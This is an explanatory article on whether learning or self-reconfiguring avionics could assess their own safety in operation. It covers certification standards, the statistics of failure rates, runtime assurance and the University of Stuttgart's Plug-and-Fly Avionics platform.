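# Self-assurance for learning-enabled avionics: can an aircraft system assess its own safety and security in operation?

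## How aircraft systems are approved, and why learning in service does not fit

Avionics are the electronic systems of an aircraft, including the computers and sensors for navigation, communication and flight control. Before an aircraft enters service, its manufacturer must convince an aviation authority that these systems work as intended and that their dangerous failures are acceptably rare. Engineers assess the design on the ground, and it then stays fixed until someone applies to change it. Self-assurance, also called self-qualification, is a proposal for systems that learn or rearrange themselves in operation. While operating, such a system would carry out part of the safety or security assessment that engineers normally complete before certification.

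Certification is the approval of an aircraft or product by the aviation authority, which is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. Qualification is the acceptance of a part, platform or tool in support of certification. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) explains that these agencies do not prescribe exact engineering practices. Professional bodies write the technical standards, which have no legal force of their own. The authority agrees with each applicant which standards will serve as the means of compliance, an accepted method for showing that the aircraft meets a rule.

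### What a manufacturer has to show

Approval starts from a piece of equipment's intended function, which is the job its specification sets for it, including performance and safety requirements. The running example here is a camera that helps an aircraft to taxi. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, describes a hypothetical function of this kind, in which a neural network finds airport signs in the camera image and conventional software reads the text on them. The function's requirements include recognising a sign less than 75 metres away within half a second, with a precision of at least 95 per cent. *Classification for Avionics Capabilities Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, by Schweiger, Annighoefer and colleagues (2021), summarises the aim of certification as intent, correctness and innocuity, meaning that the equipment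 must perform its intended function completely and correctly and do nothing else that is harmful.

Engineers next list the failure conditions, the ways the function could be lost or go wrong, and classify each by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) has five classes, and the more severe the class, the lower the permitted probability. The last column of the table gives the matching Design Assurance Level (DAL), which sets how rigorously engineers must develop the item.

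| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less (no calculation needed) | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, physical distress, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
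| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour corresponds to one event in roughly 114,000 years of continuous flight. The figure dates back to the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s the British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all catastrophic system failures combined. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft to check the total was impractical, so the authority assumed no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and allotted each an equal share, 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹. The FAA still uses the value because aircraft designed to it have proved acceptably safe in service,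 but it does not treat the number as sufficient. A calculated rate below 10⁻⁹ does not make a design acceptable if experience indicates that a catastrophic condition can occur.

A catastrophic condition must also not result from any single failure, however improbable that failure is. The FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure if the applicant cannot show that they are independent. Suppose that the program reading the taxiing camera steers an aircraft without a pilot, and a separate program catches its misreadings. If both programs run on the same processor, one fault in that processor could corrupt both the reading and the check, so the arrangement would break the rule.

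Failure probabilities suit hardware, which breaks at rates that engineers can estimate from records. A programming mistake is present in every copy of the software from the first flight and has no comparable rate. Exhaustive testing can find such mistakes in a simple system, but the FAA acknowledges that it may be impossible in a complex one because nobody can determine all the system's states. The agency therefore accepts development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation. The DAL sets how much of this work is required, but it does not give a failure rate for the finished software.

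The level depends on what the aircraft does with the output. Dmitriev and colleagues consider the same sign-reading network in three roles. If it only reads signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them, DAL D is enough. If it brakes the aircraft at a "do not enter" sign but the pilot can override it, the level could be DAL C. If a fully autonomous aircraft relies on the signs to find its way, the level rises to B or A.

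Four standards organise most of this work:

- ARP4754, from the engineering society SAE International, covers the development of the aircraft and its systems as a whole, including the assignment of DALs.
- ARP4761 covers the safety assessment. It describes methods such as the fault tree, a logical diagram that derives the probability of a dangerous condition from the failures that can cause it.
- DO-178C, from the standards body RTCA, sets objectives for developing and verifying software, and more of them apply at higher levels.
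- DO-326A, also from RTCA, covers the security process, which deals with deliberate electronic interference. The safety guidance leaves this matter aside: the FAA's definition of an external event excludes sabotage.

### Where fixed behaviour comes in

All this evidence concerns one design. Under DO-178C, as Durand and colleagues describe it, engineers must be able to trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the test cases for that code and the results of those tests. They must also show that all the code traces back to a requirement. Goodloe states the underlying idea in logical terms in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*. A system S is correct if, whenever the initial conditions ψ hold and S runs, it ends in a state where the required result φ holds. If engineers can write φ precisely, they can also work out what would violate it and test for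 that.

For the most critical software, tests must produce every possible outcome of every decision in the code, and of every condition within those decisions. Developers usually also avoid recursion and allocating memory while the program runs, because both make it harder to bound the computing resources the program needs. These practices let engineers predict the program's behaviour, and the test record is valid only for that program.

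The FAA expects at least a check of how any modification to a design affects the existing safety assessment and development assurance data. For a small change, the outcome may be a one-sentence statement that the old assessment still applies, while a large change may require a new means of compliance. In either case, people examine the new design before it carries passengers, which they cannot do if the system changes itself in flight.

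### A frozen network, a moving program and a network that keeps learning

People often discuss machine learning in aircraft as one problem, but three different assumptions are at stake.

A frozen learned component learns its behaviour from data, and engineers fix its parameters before flight, so its behaviour in service is as constant as that of any other program. However, the assumption that written requirements lead, step by step, to the code does not hold. A network may have millions of parameters, and Durand and colleagues point out that none of them corresponds to a requirement, because the training data determined their values. A dataset does not make up for the missing specification either. Goodloe asks what, beyond gigabytes of example pictures, would specify a hummingbird.

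How much this matters depends on the DAL. Dmitriev and colleagues trained their sign reader mainly on images from a flight simulator, and reviewed the training images as part of the requirements. The network exceeded 99 per cent average precision on a test set that combined simulated images with about 50 real ones. They conclude that such a function can meet the DO-178C objectives for DAL D, but they found gaps from DAL C upwards. For instance, there is no agreed equivalent for neural networks of the analysis that checks how thoroughly tests exercise the software's internal structure. The evidence is limited, because the tests ran on a PC and the study did not cover integration with a real camera and onboard computer. Still, it suggests that frozen networks are difficult to certify because their parameters cannot be traced to requirements. Schweiger and colleagues also consider it possible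 to certify frozen networks where testers can cover the inputs and engineers can write verifiable requirements.

Reconfiguration breaks a different assumption, even when no machine learning is involved. The system moves programs between computers, for example after a hardware failure, without changing their approved behaviour. But the safety assessment assumed a particular arrangement. If the sign reader moves to the processor that already hosts its independent check, the two are no longer independent, and the fault tree no longer describes the aircraft. Engineers can assess a few arrangements in advance, but ten programs can be placed on five computers in 5¹⁰ ways, nearly ten million, before any rule excludes some of them. A later section describes a laboratory platform at the University of Stuttgart that addresses this case.

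Online learning, which continues in operation, undermines the assumption that the software in flight is the software engineers verified. Durand and colleagues exclude it from their certification framework because the aircraft would be relying on an unverified model after the first update. Schweiger and colleagues add that the system's later behaviour depends on surroundings it has not yet encountered, so nobody can test that behaviour beforehand. An online learner also has the same traceability problem as a frozen network.

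The FAA makes the same distinction in its roadmap for AI safety, which calls for separate assurance methods for "learned" (static) and "learning" (dynamic) AI. Assurance of learned AI can form part of design and validation, according to the passage quoted in Urban Air Mobility News. Learning AI systems may adapt in ways that risk "weakening their original safety profile", as quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

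The difficulty is much older than the current interest in AI. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, reviewed five decades of research into adaptive flight control and found no commercial use of controllers with learning algorithms, which he attributed to certification. Manufacturers had adopted only gain scheduling, in which the controller switches between settings that engineers worked out beforehand. NASA had tested a learning controller on an F-15, with networks that kept learning in the air, and Schweiger and colleagues report that it coped well with abnormal aircraft configurations. But a test flight does not require proof that every later state of the network will be safe. Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, traced the problem to reliance on standards, which distil experience with earlier systems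 and so lag behind when technology changes quickly.

### The proposal that a system assess itself

Schweiger and colleagues arrive at self-assurance through a survey of 19 applications of AI in avionics. They classify each by, among other things, whether it learns offline or online, how severe a malfunction would be and whether anyone has experience with certifying it. Seven of the 19 learn online. They do not regard certification as mandatory for four of these, such as predictors for maintenance. The other three are fully autonomous flight, adaptive flight controllers and automatic countermeasures against cyber-attacks. All three need certification, and Schweiger and colleagues find no experience with certifying any of them. The taxiing camera falls under visual navigation, which they class as offline learning with potentially catastrophic malfunctions.

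Schweiger and colleagues judge whether an AI application is ready for use by how engineers could establish trust in it. They consider it ready if it has no effect on safety, is small enough to test completely, or runs under runtime assurance, an architecture in which a trusted monitor checks an untrusted function and switches to a trusted fallback when the function misbehaves. They argue that even a network that keeps learning could fly inside such a "safety container". They consider small networks almost ready if a theorem prover can establish their properties, although they know of no qualified prover. Object recognition without a monitor is not ready, in their view, because nobody can test all possible images, and online learning without a monitor seems to them incompatible with the regulations.

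The paper proposes self-assurance for online learning. It suggests that a system that learns in operation could become airworthy if parts of its qualification also ran during operation, and that safety or security assessments could run on board if the system held sufficient knowledge about its intended function. It mentions one project that was attempting this, PAFA-ONE, which dealt with self-organising avionics modules. According to the paper, certifiable self-assurance methods "are not available today", and acceptance by an authority was a long way off. The proposal is a short entry in a list of research needs, with no method or experiment, and it leaves open whether anyone can meet these conditions.

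Self-assurance differs from the built-in tests that many aircraft systems already run at power-up. Those tests keep a finished assessment valid, but they cannot redo it. The FAA encourages them because they shorten the time for which a hidden failure can persist. Its guidance gives a simple example: if a hidden failure is present with a probability of 1/1000, and the second failure that would complete the catastrophe occurs at 10⁻⁶ per hour, the combined rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour. For the taxiing camera, a built-in test might confirm that the camera delivers an image and that the memory is intact. But if the network learned an unfamiliar style of sign during a day's operation, a memory test that compares the network with the approved copy would report the new parameters as corruption. If the designers exempted the parameters from the test, it would accept any values.

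Runtime assurance can handle a changing network, within limits. Schweiger and colleagues describe a simulated taxiing demonstration in which a learned component tracked the centreline and the safety architecture could let the aircraft proceed, slow it or stop it. The aircraft had to slow down or even halt when the network could not process its input in time. Halting is usually harmless on a taxiway but impossible on final approach, and Schweiger and colleagues rule the method out for functions that have to keep working after a failure. The monitor also checks only the current output. If a camera-based network had learned badly, the aircraft might stop at every junction, and the monitor would not establish whether the altered network still met its requirements.

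With self-assurance, onboard software would reopen the assessment before the altered network took over. It would have to determine what a misread sign could lead to on this aircraft, whether the check on the camera was still independent of it, and whether the probability of a dangerous misreading remained within the limit for its severity class. The first two tasks require a machine-readable description of the functions, the hardware and how they fail, which engineers can write. The probability is harder to establish. The 99 per cent that Dmitriev and colleagues measured is a rate per sign for a fixed network, on a test set of roughly 200 images. Converting it into a failure rate per flight hour requires knowing how many signs an aircraft meets and how often a misreading does harm, and the measured rate would no longer be valid after the next update.

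## What an onboard assessment would have to prove

The idea of leaving part of certification until a system is in operation predates the 2021 proposal by Schweiger and colleagues. Rushby proposed it in *Just-in-Time Certification* (2007) for systems that choose their configuration at startup or while running, and in *Runtime Certification* (2008) he considered what such systems should check. Both papers, from the research institute SRI International, argue from principle and past incidents, and neither reports a prototype.

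### Which parts of certification could move into operation

Rushby describes certification as a judgement that rests on claims, evidence and an argument connecting them. An assurance case sets out all three in a structured way to argue that a system is fit for a stated use. A standard such as DO-178 mostly prescribes the evidence and leaves the argument implicit. Making the argument explicit matters for an onboard assessment because it separates the steps that a computer can calculate from those that need a person, and only the calculations can be done in operation. People would still have to decide before the flight which risks are acceptable.

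On an aircraft whose programs share computers, configuration data allots memory, processor time and communication channels to each program. This data can run to 50,000 lines, and a mistake in it can disable many functions at once. Engineers would struggle to test every possible configuration, but an onboard assessment would only have to check the one that the system is about to adopt. In the taxiing example, the software would check the proposed new place for the sign reader without having to consider the millions of other arrangements.

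Rushby also considers systems whose components work out at runtime how to interact. Each component would publish a model of its behaviour and what it needs to operate safely. Software would then use these models to assemble the system or to generate a monitor for it. Engineers would still have to do much of the work on the ground, showing that each component's model matches its real behaviour, that the models agree on what the components assume about one another, and that the combination meets the safety claims. They would also have to show that the software never draws a false conclusion from correct models.

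In the 2008 paper, Rushby states that runtime methods should not replace the assessment before deployment. He writes the central step of an assurance case as a theorem:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

Here S is the system, R is the requirement, and A₁ to Aₙ are the assumptions under which S satisfies R. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows by proof. For the taxiing camera, one assumption might be that the independent check runs on a different processor from the sign reader. Engineers would prove the theorem before flight, and onboard software would test whether the assumptions still hold. This arrangement suits a system that moves unchanged programs between computers. Online learning changes S, so the proof no longer applies unless it covers every version that learning could produce.

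Later studies of adaptive systems found the same difficulty. Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015), in *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, surveyed adaptive and intelligent algorithms for NASA and identified the certification gaps of each approach. They report serious barriers because current practice requires complete verification before operation. In *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a report the FAA sponsored but did not adopt as policy, Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) explain why testing does not remove the barrier. A learning system adjusts parameters that can take infinitely many values even within a limited range, so nobody can test them all. Testers may not even know what output to expect, because they cannot observe what the system has learned.

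Wilkinson and colleagues recommend limiting what learning can change. Engineers would set a verifiable range for each learned parameter, and monitors like those Rushby proposed would trigger a fallback if a parameter left its range or an assumption failed. However, they knew of no way to divide the learned states into manageable classes or measure how many of those states the verification had covered. Their example was an adaptive flight controller. The approach would be less useful for a sign reader with millions of parameters, since limits on individual parameters give little help in predicting which signs the network will misread.

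### Seven requirements

Rushby's argument and the approval rules together imply seven requirements for an onboard assessment that takes over part of the engineers' work, though Rushby gives no such list.

The assessment needs a complete and correct model of the intended function. Software can only compare the system with a description, so it will miss any requirement that the description omits. The model must also cover the physical aircraft. In Rushby's example, a jet engine must deliver no more than idle thrust while its thrust reverser doors are unlatched, because higher thrust could blow the doors off. Nobody could discover this rule by studying only the messages between the engine and reverser controllers. Wilkinson and colleagues add that engineers have no known criterion for reliably determining when a set of requirements is complete.

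A good model is of little use without accurate information about the system's current state. A faulty component should publish a different model from a healthy one, but the fault may also cause it to publish the wrong model. For sensors, Rushby suggests that each one report an interval that should contain the true value, and widen it when conditions are poor. If at most f sensors are faulty, software can combine the intervals from 2f + 1 sensors into one that is certain to contain the true value, so three sensors are enough to tolerate one fault.

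Such a guarantee fails when there are more faults than the designers assumed. On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, made a series of wild excursions because its autopilot was responding to essentially random data. The unit that supplied the data had restarted with two faulty accelerometers, but its restart algorithm assumed that at most one would be faulty. Rushby thinks a monitor could not have checked this assumption directly, because it is not always feasible to detect which components are faulty.

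Engineers must develop the assessment software to the same level as the function it releases, because wrongly approving a change can be as severe as a failure of the function itself. An assessment that releases a sign reader for an aircraft without a pilot would need DAL B or A. One that rearranges shared computers would need the level of the most critical program on them. Even the highest level does not guarantee correct software. Rushby cites an analysis of avionics code at levels A and B that found significant numbers of anomalies, with no discernible difference between the two levels.

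The assessment must also be independent of what it evaluates, for the same reason that the sign reader and its check must not share a processor. Without adequate isolation, a malfunctioning program could overwrite the assessment software's memory or take up all the processor's time. Rushby therefore requires partitioning, which prevents programs on a shared computer from interfering with one another, before components can be assessed separately. But partitioning does not protect against bad data that both programs use. If the assessment relied on the sign reader's camera, a fogged lens could cause errors in both.

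The assessment has to reach a verdict within a bounded time. This is difficult because the software may have to search an enormous number of possibilities to find a safe course of action. Rushby suggests that it could choose among strategies that engineers prepared in advance, or start from a safe default and look for improvements while time remains. The software can also save time by diagnosing a fault only as precisely as it needs to choose a response. Rushby observes that there are only four responses to a jet engine fault: do nothing, reduce power, shut the engine down or discharge its fire extinguisher. If time runs out, the system would have to treat the missing verdict as a refusal.

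An authority that lets software carry out a step of the assessment must be able to inspect the evidence later and find out why the software approved a change. Rushby imagines the software generating a certificate, similar to the proofs that some theorem provers produce for a separate program to check. For a relocated sign reader, the certificate might record the known faults, the calculated failure probability and the version of the platform model (the machine-readable description on which the assessment relies). Pilots who have to take part in a recovery need an explanation sooner. Rushby wants them to understand the possible states of the system and the reasons for the recommended action.

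Finally, the aircraft needs a safe default for when the assessment is negative. If the software rejects an update to the sign reader, the aircraft can keep using the old network. But after a processor failure, the old arrangement no longer exists, and rejecting every new one could leave the aircraft without the function. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, point out that current safety assurance relies on handing authority to a human in such cases. An aircraft without a pilot would need another solution.

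An automatic fallback can be more hazardous than the fault it is meant to mitigate. Rushby illustrates this with American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 whose displays went blank on 12 May 1997 while the pilots were trying to recover from a major upset. The display system had reset itself after measuring a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second, which its designers had considered implausible, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast.

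The difficulty of certifying a switch between controllers also depends on its direction. In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, Rushby says engineers roughly know how to certify a system where a certified controller takes over from an untrusted one at the edge of a safe envelope. He is much more pessimistic about switching to an adaptive controller after an aircraft is damaged: "Automated switchover is impossible to certify in my view."

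### Why flying hours cannot supply the proof

The permitted failure rates are too low for an onboard assessment to rely on the failure rate observed in service.

Suppose that failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in t hours is then e^(−λt). To show with 95 per cent confidence that λ is below 10⁻⁹, the test must last so long that a system with a rate of exactly 10⁻⁹ would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing it without a failure:

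e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / 10⁻⁹ = 3 × 10⁹ hours

That is about 342,000 years for one copy of the system, or 342 years for a thousand copies running day and night. If one failure occurs during the test, the required time rises to about 4.7 × 10⁹ hours.

Bloomfield and Rushby make the same point differently in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised 2025). If engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without failing, the odds that it will run for another n hours are about even. A test of 10⁹ hours without failure would therefore give about even odds of another 10⁹. They estimate that all aircraft of a modern type together make 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights over their operational life, averaging 90 minutes each. That is at most 1.5 × 10⁹ hours, so the whole type would retire with at most half the necessary record.

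Online learning makes the problem worse because each update restarts the record of operating hours. If 1,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year and all received the same new version of the sign reader every day, each version would accumulate about 8,200 hours. Without a failure, those hours would support a failure rate of at most about 4 × 10⁻⁴ per hour with 95 per cent confidence, which is enough for a minor failure condition but not for a major one. If each aircraft learned separately, each version would accumulate only about eight hours.

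Engineers cannot assume that testing will establish even a modest failure rate. Rushby puts the limit of direct measurement for software-intensive systems at about 10⁻³. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that, for a statistically valid result, engineers must draw the tests at random from an accurate description of the conditions in service and judge correctly whether the system passed each one. For the taxiing camera, the test images would have to reflect the mix of airports, weather and light that the aircraft will meet. The calculation also assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is doubtful for a system that keeps changing.

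Authorities can accept conventional systems because they do not rely on testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how confidence from examining a design reduces the amount of testing needed. If engineers are already 95 per cent confident that a system contains no faults, then n hours without failure make another 10n hours without failure likely. During the first year of service, when few aircraft carry the system, confidence in the next 10⁵ hours might be enough. This would take 10⁴ hours of testing, which is feasible, and the first year's experience would then support confidence in the second. The method depends on the initial 95 per cent confidence, and engineers must separately justify the assumption that the earlier record still applies after software updates.

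### What to do when the design is opaque

The initial confidence has to come from understanding why a system works. A network's parameters do not explain this, and Bloomfield and Rushby know of no strong method to guarantee that good performance on training examples carries over to similar inputs. They consider such understanding infeasible for current learned components, and conclude that safety cannot depend mainly on those components being free of faults. An onboard fault tree would therefore not have a low enough probability of misreading for the most severe failure conditions.

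Their remedy is a form of runtime assurance, in which simpler systems, or guards, surround the learned component. They call this the dependability perspective and contrast it with the trustworthiness perspective, which tries to assure the component itself, for example through careful training and testing. They see merit in both and expect real systems to combine them.

The strongest arrangement has a guard that does not use machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a specified block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect that the aircraft is leaving the block, and a conventional guidance system can steer it back, whatever the learned component does. For the taxiing aircraft, a conventional program could compare its position with a stored map and brake before the edge of the taxiway, but the program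 could not detect a vehicle parked on the taxiway.

A guard that has to recognise vehicles usually needs machine learning itself, and its checks depend on how accurately it perceives its surroundings. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle in Arizona. As Bloomfield and Rushby recount, its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her, from a vehicle to "other" and later to a bicycle, so it never established where she was heading. A safety check that used this information could have calculated everything correctly and still missed the danger.

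A second network with different training data might catch some of the first one's errors. If each failed once in 10⁴ uses and the failures were independent, they would fail together once in 10⁸ uses. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diverse components are generally more reliable than single ones, but see no feasible way to validate that the failures are independent. Some scenes are hard to interpret, and both networks may misread them. Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the operation. For instance, an autonomous shuttle bus on an isolated track does not need sophisticated perception.

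This suggests a more limited task for self-assurance than calculating how often a learned component fails. The onboard software could confirm that a conventional guard is working, is still independent of the network and has hardware failure rates within the limit. Engineers would have assessed the guard's software before flight. The argument then needs only weak assumptions about the network, but it works only for hazards that the guard can detect and respond to safely.

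### Circularity, shared errors and missing hazards

Assessment software must itself be assessed. If it is fixed, engineers can do this once on the ground by ordinary methods, which avoids an endless regress. Rushby adds that engineers already trust automated analysis when they design a system, and asks why they should not trust the same techniques in operation. He thinks the results could be more credible in operation, since the software needs to consider only the states reachable from the current one. A certificate would also help, because engineers could concentrate on the small program that checks the proof instead of the large one that finds it.

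This is a good reply for reconfiguration, as long as the assessment software does not itself learn. However, an engineer on the ground can question a strange result before anyone acts on it, while in flight the result may take effect within seconds. Also, a valid proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the model.

The model may contain the same mistake as the system. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled fuel transfer, and the healthier one was in charge. A fault prevented that computer from sending commands to the pumps. The backup did not take over, because it required an indication that both computers had failed.

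Rushby attributes the incident to faulty requirements, so a monitor that checked the low-level requirements would not have detected it. An onboard assessment with a model copied from those requirements would also have missed it. He recommends monitoring properties that come from the safety analysis of the whole aircraft, such as a rule that the fuel pumps must run at least once an hour. Checking that rule would have revealed the problem whatever its cause. This approach reduces the risk of shared errors but does not remove it, because the people who write the safety analysis can share a false belief with the system's designers.

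The hardest objection to answer concerns hazards missing from the model. Rushby suggests recording how the software behaves during testing and raising an alarm when its behaviour in service departs from that record. An alarm can reveal an unforeseen problem, but it may also mean that the aircraft has entered a harmless situation the tests did not cover. If that is the likelier explanation, he would log the anomaly and take no immediate action. The blank displays on Flight 903 show why this caution is sensible, but it also means that the system may do nothing when the hazard is real.

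Engineers on the ground also miss hazards, and Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that hazard analysis is not an exact science. Aviation compensates by investigating incidents and correcting the whole fleet, and in extreme cases by grounding it, as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if it keeps flying after a fault is found and some repairs are imperfect. Logs from an onboard assessment could help incident investigations. But if every aircraft has learned something different, a failure on one gives investigators less information about the others, and they may have no single correction to apply.

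## A laboratory platform that must approve its own changes

The prototype closest to self-assurance is Plug-and-Fly Avionics (PAFA), from the Institute of Aircraft Systems at the University of Stuttgart. PAFA is a network of aircraft computers with software that assigns programs to computers and is meant to change those assignments in flight. Before a new arrangement takes effect, a separate piece of onboard software called the virtual qualification authority must assess it. PAFA rearranges software blocks that engineers have already qualified on the ground, but it does not learn.

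The motive is partly economic. Modern aircraft run many programs on shared computers (Integrated Modular Avionics), and engineers must set millions of parameters to configure the computers and the data traffic between them. Björn Annighoefer, whose team works on PAFA, says in the university's research magazine, forschung leben (2022), that configuration takes a great deal of time because a mistake in it can be as dangerous as a mistake in the software. He hopes that automating part of this work will help the makers of air taxis and drones, who cannot spread the cost of approval over a large fleet of airliners.

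### The forerunner configured itself before operation

*The Adaptive Avionics Platform* (Annighoefer, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier, less ambitious system from the same group, demonstrated with a cabin management system made from commercial computers and an Ethernet network. Once switched on, the platform took 2.5 minutes to detect its modules and their connections, distribute the programs among the modules and set up the message routes. A further check compared the detected layout with the expected one and reported errors such as a missing module or a wrong interface.

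The team then introduced faults one at a time. They broke each connection, silenced computing modules, and silenced or corrupted the modules that handle inputs and outputs. The platform recovered from every one of these faults. Application developers had to write only one plain version of each program because the platform handled the redundancy.

The system was unsuitable for critical functions. It lacked hard real-time behaviour, meaning guaranteed results before a fixed deadline, and its operating system was not certified. The usual aircraft operating systems lacked features that self-configuration needs, and aircraft data networks relied on fixed routes. Annighoefer, Riedlinger and colleagues nevertheless thought that existing methods could certify the result of self-configuration, because the configuration stayed the same during operation. PAFA changes its configuration in flight and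 so loses this advantage, which the virtual qualification authority is supposed to make up for.

### How the 2021 design divides the work

In *The Concept of an Autonomic Avionics Platform*, Annighoefer, Reinhart and colleagues (2021) set out the design for PAFA, with an airliner of about 50 shared computers and 4,000 functions and peripherals in mind. They expected the platform to need a new arrangement after hardware failures (about once in 10,000 hours), when the flight phase or task changed (about every ten minutes), and for maintenance or upgrades (about every 100 hours). Flight phases matter because some functions reserve computing power they rarely use. Annighoefer's example in forschung leben is the control of doors and landing gear, which is active only for short periods. If the computers could use that reserved capacity for something else, the aircraft would need less equipment.

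The design builds each function from small blocks called basic tasks, such as receiving a sensor value or calculating a control command. Annighoefer outlined this idea earlier in Aviation Today's *From Model-Driven Avionics System Development to 'Plug&Fly' Avionics*. Engineers qualify the blocks in advance and describe how failures spread through them. The developer of a function connects the blocks and states how safe the function must be, and the platform adds the copies needed to meet that requirement.

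Each computer has four partitions, which are sections with fixed memory and time slots. They follow ARINC 653, the accepted standard for separating programs on a shared aircraft computer. The contents of some partitions can change.

| Partition | Task | DAL |
|---|---|---|
| Planning intelligence | Detects changes and works out a new arrangement | Low |
| Virtual qualification authority | Assesses the proposed arrangement and releases or rejects it | A |
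| Live execution unit | Runs the current arrangement | A |
| Verification execution unit | Runs the proposed arrangement without controlling anything | A |

The planning software does the hardest computation. It must decide how many copies of each task the function needs, add voting between the copies, and place them on computers without exceeding the available memory, time and network capacity. Annighoefer and colleagues doubted that planning algorithms would soon be simple and predictable enough for a high DAL. The design therefore treats every plan as untrusted and has the authority check it, which is easier than producing it. The live execution unit only follows a schedule that fixes when each task runs and a routing table that fixes where each signal goes.

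### From a proposed plan to a working arrangement

Suppose a computer fails while the aircraft is taxiing, and that computer was running one copy of the conventional program that reads the text on airport signs. The planner detects the loss and proposes starting a new copy on another computer.

The authority first checks the information behind the plan. Each device must prove its identity, for example with a digital signature, so that a misidentified or forged device is not included in the calculation. Every computer has its own copy of the authority, and the copies must agree that they are checking the same plan. Otherwise two computers might start incompatible arrangements.

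The next step is to assess safety and security. For safety, the software derives a fault tree from the computers' failure rates and the proposed placement of the tasks, then compares the resulting probabilities with the limits in the specification. For security, the proposal is to generate attack trees, which set out how an intruder could cause a dangerous condition. *A safety concept for self-adaptive avionics* (Brunner, 2025) works out the safety calculation, which the next section examines. This step should also catch a plan that puts the text reader on the same computer as its independent check.

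The verification execution unit then runs a trial of the new arrangement on current signals, while the platform blocks its outputs so that it cannot move anything on the aircraft. The authority checks that the functions run as specified and that their results arrive on time. If a signal is missing, the trial takes it from the live unit or a recording. The trial could confirm that a brake command appears at the right moment, but not that the aircraft slows down as intended. Annighoefer and colleagues acknowledge this limit and would have engineers on the ground validate each function.

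If the result is positive, the copies of the authority confirm their decision with one another. The two execution units then swap roles within a single processing cycle, so the tested arrangement goes live without interruption.

When the authority rejects a plan, or the planner finds none, the platform changes nothing. The functions should continue because other copies are still running. Conventional redundancy provides the required level of safety from the start, and reconfiguration only restores the spare copies after a failure. The assessment can therefore take some time without interrupting a function, but that time is limited because another failure may occur while the aircraft has fewer spares.

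The planner can then try again with less demanding goals. It may propose a reduced version of a function, or switch off redundant copies and low-priority functions and report that the aircraft needs maintenance. Such a plan might not meet the original safety limits. The 2021 paper does not specify which limits the authority should then apply, although the choice would matter most when the aircraft is already in trouble. If the authority always applied the original limits, it might reject the best arrangement still available. Someone would have to approve any lower limits before the flight.

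### What remains for engineers on the ground

The virtual qualification authority would take over only part of a human authority's work. Engineers at the platform provider, the integrator and the developer of each function would still do every check that does not depend on the arrangement. They would also have to prove beforehand that the connected blocks produce the desired behaviour. One proposed method gives each block a contract stating what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. A theorem prover then checks that the contracts are compatible.

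Some parts of certification are hard to automate. Certain objectives require evidence from someone independent of the developer. Annighoefer and colleagues suggest that authorities might waive this requirement if the assessment method is qualified, but otherwise the aircraft would need two dissimilar virtual authorities. Either solution adds to the work of developing software that already has to meet DAL A, which they call a huge challenge. The platform would also have to produce readable evidence of its decisions on request.

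The design barely covers learned components, and its assumptions make them hard to include. It has no barriers between the functions inside the live execution unit because every basic task is required to meet DAL A and have no side effects. The neural network that finds airport signs could not meet that condition, since Dmitriev and colleagues found gaps in the available methods from DAL C upwards. Engineers could give the network its own partition and let the authority assess where it runs. But the authority does not examine how a block works inside, so it would account for how often the network's computer fails, but not how often the network misreads a sign. If the network also learned in service, its behaviour would change while its entry in the platform model stayed the same.

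### The platform model and its 190 classes

All these checks depend on the platform model. The Stuttgart group calls it the "consciousness" because it holds the platform's knowledge about itself, but it is a structured database. It describes:

- the computers and peripherals, where they are and how they are connected
- the resources of each device, the tasks it can run and the longest time each task may take
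- the ways in which devices fail and how often they do so
- the logic of each function, with its requirements for safety, security and timing
- the current placement of tasks and signals, with their schedules

For the text reader, the model would record the half-second deadline, the memory the program needs and the computers that can run it. A computer's location can also affect the assessment, because one in a hot or vibrating part of the aircraft may fail more often than the same computer elsewhere.

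The group's prototype is the Open Avionics Architecture Model, which engineers already use to plan conventional avionics. In 2021 it still lacked finished descriptions of security requirements, degraded modes, function priorities, and how failures and threats spread. The authority would need all of these to make its assessment or respond to a rejected plan.

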